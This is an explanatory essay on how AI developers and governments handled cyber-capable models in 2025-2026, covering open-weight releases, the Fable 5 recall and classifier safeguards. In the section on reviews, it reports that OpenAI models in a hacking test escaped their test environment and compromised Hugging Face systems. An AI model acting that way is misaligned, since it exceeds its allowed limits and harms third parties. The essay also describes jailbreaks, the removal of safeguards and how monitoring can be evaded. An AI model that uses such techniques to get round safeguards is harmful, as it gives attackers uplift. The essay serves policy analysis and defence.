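In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Users could retrain the models not to refuse, so testing their refusals would have revealed little about the risk. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained the larger model themselves, using reinforcement learning on biology and hacking tasks to try to make it as capable as possible in both fields.

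The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI judged this acceptable and released both models.

In the test, OpenAI assumed a strong attacker with expertise in training models and plenty of computing power. If a team like that can't make the model dangerous, an amateur with the same weights probably can't either, so OpenAI didn't need to estimate how many attempts anyone would make. But the test used the retraining methods of 2025, and the weights will still be in circulation when people have better ones. The approach also works only if the model stays below the danger threshold after retraining. Otherwise, the developer has to keep the weights private and rely on other safeguards.

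### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes the model as the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

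This decision denied access to everyone outside the programme, from amateurs to states, so it didn't depend on how well a classifier would withstand attacks. Attackers could then gain access only through theft or insiders. Contractors did gain access that month, through the flaw described earlier.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability, so the restriction could only give defenders time. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That number overstates the protection gained, because someone still has to fix each vulnerability and, as WannaCry showed, users have to install the fix.

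OpenAI makes a similar case for equipping defenders first. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. Small organisations with nobody to repair their systems benefit least from such a window, however early they are warned.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch.

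The split let the public use the model's other abilities, but it relied on the classifiers to keep attackers from using its hacking ability. The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the classifiers, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the successful ones quickly through monitoring. This approach mainly defends against attackers with few or moderate resources. A state could pay for an expensive jailbreak, but would then have to avoid detection while using it.

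Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can do this monitoring, and says the requirement has hurt it with customers. A state could spread a search over a year, so that any 30 days of data would contain only a small part of it.

### The recall of Fable 5

The public had Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

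Anthropic said the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. According to CyberScoop, the administration was alarmed by a report in which Amazon claimed to have jailbroken Fable's cyber capabilities. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* adds that officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and that Fable would then return to general release. On this account, the government saw the jailbreak as a defect to repair and did not object to public release after that.

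Anthropic complied but argued that there was little to fix. It said the technique amounted to asking for an ordinary code review, which defenders do every day. It then tested other models on the same work and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

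If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift and would score at or near the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

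### Was the recall justified?

On 12 June officials couldn't know whether the safeguard had worse weaknesses than the one Amazon had found. A safeguard that someone gets around within three days may have others, and this one limited public access to an exceptionally capable hacking tool. A short suspension does little harm compared with a serious attack.

Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. The main disagreement is over what one jailbreak shows about a model's safeguards. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got through only in the classifiers' safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak there is weak evidence about how well the classifiers block dangerous requests. Anthropic has the better argument about the size of the risk, based on what both sides have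 since made public. The government's caution was easier to defend in the first days than in the third week.

Export controls were also poorly suited to these attackers, because they restrict access by nationality, which has little to do with skill, money or intent. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign hospital's security team lost access. A foreign attacker who lost access could have switched to Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that could find the same vulnerabilities.

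The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders whom Glasswing was meant to favour, though they were the first to get it back. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

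Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process for this set out in law.

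### What the new classifier changed

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who kept repeating the request would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, in which case repeating the request would gain very little. But the 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, and a variation on it might get through more often.

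Tom's Hardware pointed out that the classifier recognises the reported request and leaves the model's ability intact, which is true of classifiers in general. FAR.AI's July test, which found no universal jailbreak, is better evidence on the new version.

The change probably took little away from attackers. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

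The downside for other users is clearer. Even before the recall, many had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security researchers have particular reason to object, because the classifiers deliberately block ambiguous work such as searching for vulnerabilities. Researchers outside the trusted programme therefore lose the help that would be most useful to them. Anthropic also opened a scheme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, but this doesn't unblock their own work.

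### Reviews and pauses since the summer

OpenAI's next decisions followed an incident with no outside attacker. In July 2026, its models, running with reduced safeguards for a hacking test, escaped the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber, the highest in the company's framework. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

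In November the company described a safety review that a model and its safeguards must pass before each wider stage of use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the stages:

| Stage | What OpenAI checks or does | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolates the model from the live internet and has teams of models try to escape | The model's own actions |
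| Use by employees | Tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors detect unsafe actions | The model's own actions, now with internet access |
| Public release | Runs further safety tests, and has outsiders test the protections against misuse | Outside attackers, as well as the model |

The last column is an interpretation, but it shows why a model can pass two reviews without anyone establishing how much it would cost to jailbreak. A person with $500 and a short program becomes a threat only at public release, while a thief is a threat from the first stage because the weights already exist.

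OpenAI has used these reviews to delay several models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. According to EconoTimes, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a Critical rating for cyber, which OpenAI had considered possible in August.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable ones (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted that delay.

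The release pause is aimed at outsiders who would reach a new model through Anthropic's own service, since theirs are the requests a misuse classifier screens. It doesn't stop a state from stealing a finished model that the company is withholding. The passage Johnson quotes also doesn't specify which attackers the improved classifiers must stop or how expensive a jailbreak must become. Without such a target, people outside the company can't tell whether it has ended the pause at the right time.

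Some outsiders may be able to judge, since Johnson reports that Anthropic has given testers from METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators at AI companies and to limit training or deploying models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

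### When a release can't be undone

When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it, trained a new classifier and brought it back within 19 days. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of this, and it cannot count or limit attempts on copies that people run privately.

A cautious closed release therefore delays attackers only until someone publishes an equally capable open model. CAISI, the US testing centre, compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and AISI did so separately. (Z.ai is Zhipu's name outside China.) The table combines their findings with those of Fasano and colleagues on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

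| Open-weight model | Earlier closed model with similar results | Type of work | Approximate gap | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | General capability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 months | CAISI, AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Long simulated attacks | 7 months | AISI |
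| GLM-5.3, by September 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Building complete exploits | 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |

Project Glasswing's head start over users of open models thus lasted about five months. GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to extend it. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. If each attempt had a 64% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and so has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber.

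Attackers can remove a model's safeguards instead of repeatedly trying to get past them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. RAND's individual professional hacker could afford that. An amateur might pay nothing, since only one person has to remove the safeguards and publish the modified model.

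### The case for open weights

Openness has substantial benefits, and AISI lists several. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own tasks. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs direct access to the weights.

Open models are also cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A small company that can't get into a trusted-access programme could use an open model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders as well as attackers.

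The Fable recall strengthened another argument for openness. One government's order cut off customers around the world overnight, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. AISI also counts it as a benefit that a provider can't change or retire a downloaded model. This makes open models more dependable for users such as hospitals, but it also means that no one can take a model away from a criminal who has downloaded it.

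Supporters of a release can also argue that it adds little risk if similar models are already available. OpenAI's 2025 comparison with other open-weight models and Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 both fit this reasoning. The argument is sound for a single release, but if every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes, and after ten releases the total increase may be large. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did when it tested against its High level.

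### What the House chairmen want

The House report, published on 20 November 2026, reads at first like a case against openness. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two committees, wrote it. They worry mainly that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese models, as they once did on Chinese telecoms equipment and drones. Their main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

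The chairmen also warn about misuse, citing public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cyber capabilities, but their own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview still shows a gap of about five months. Their stronger argument is that the closed models of five months earlier were already dangerous, so even a steady lag is much less reassuring than it was in 2025.

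The report's remedies mostly address dependence. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists proposals to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, record which models a product contains, and build up American open-weight AI. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

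These measures could protect companies from a model with hidden flaws or a supplier that changes its terms. They would do little to stop attackers, who don't follow procurement rules and can download a model wherever it was made. An American open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 could not be recalled either. The chairmen therefore object much more to Chinese control of open models than to openness itself.

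Companies that rent out computers for running large open models are one remaining point of control. OpenAI wants governments to require these hosts, along with developers and users, to secure the systems they control. If the rules also required hosts to monitor for misuse, attackers who can't afford their own hardware would again depend on a company that could count their attempts and close their accounts. Criminal organisations and states with their own computers could avoid this monitoring.
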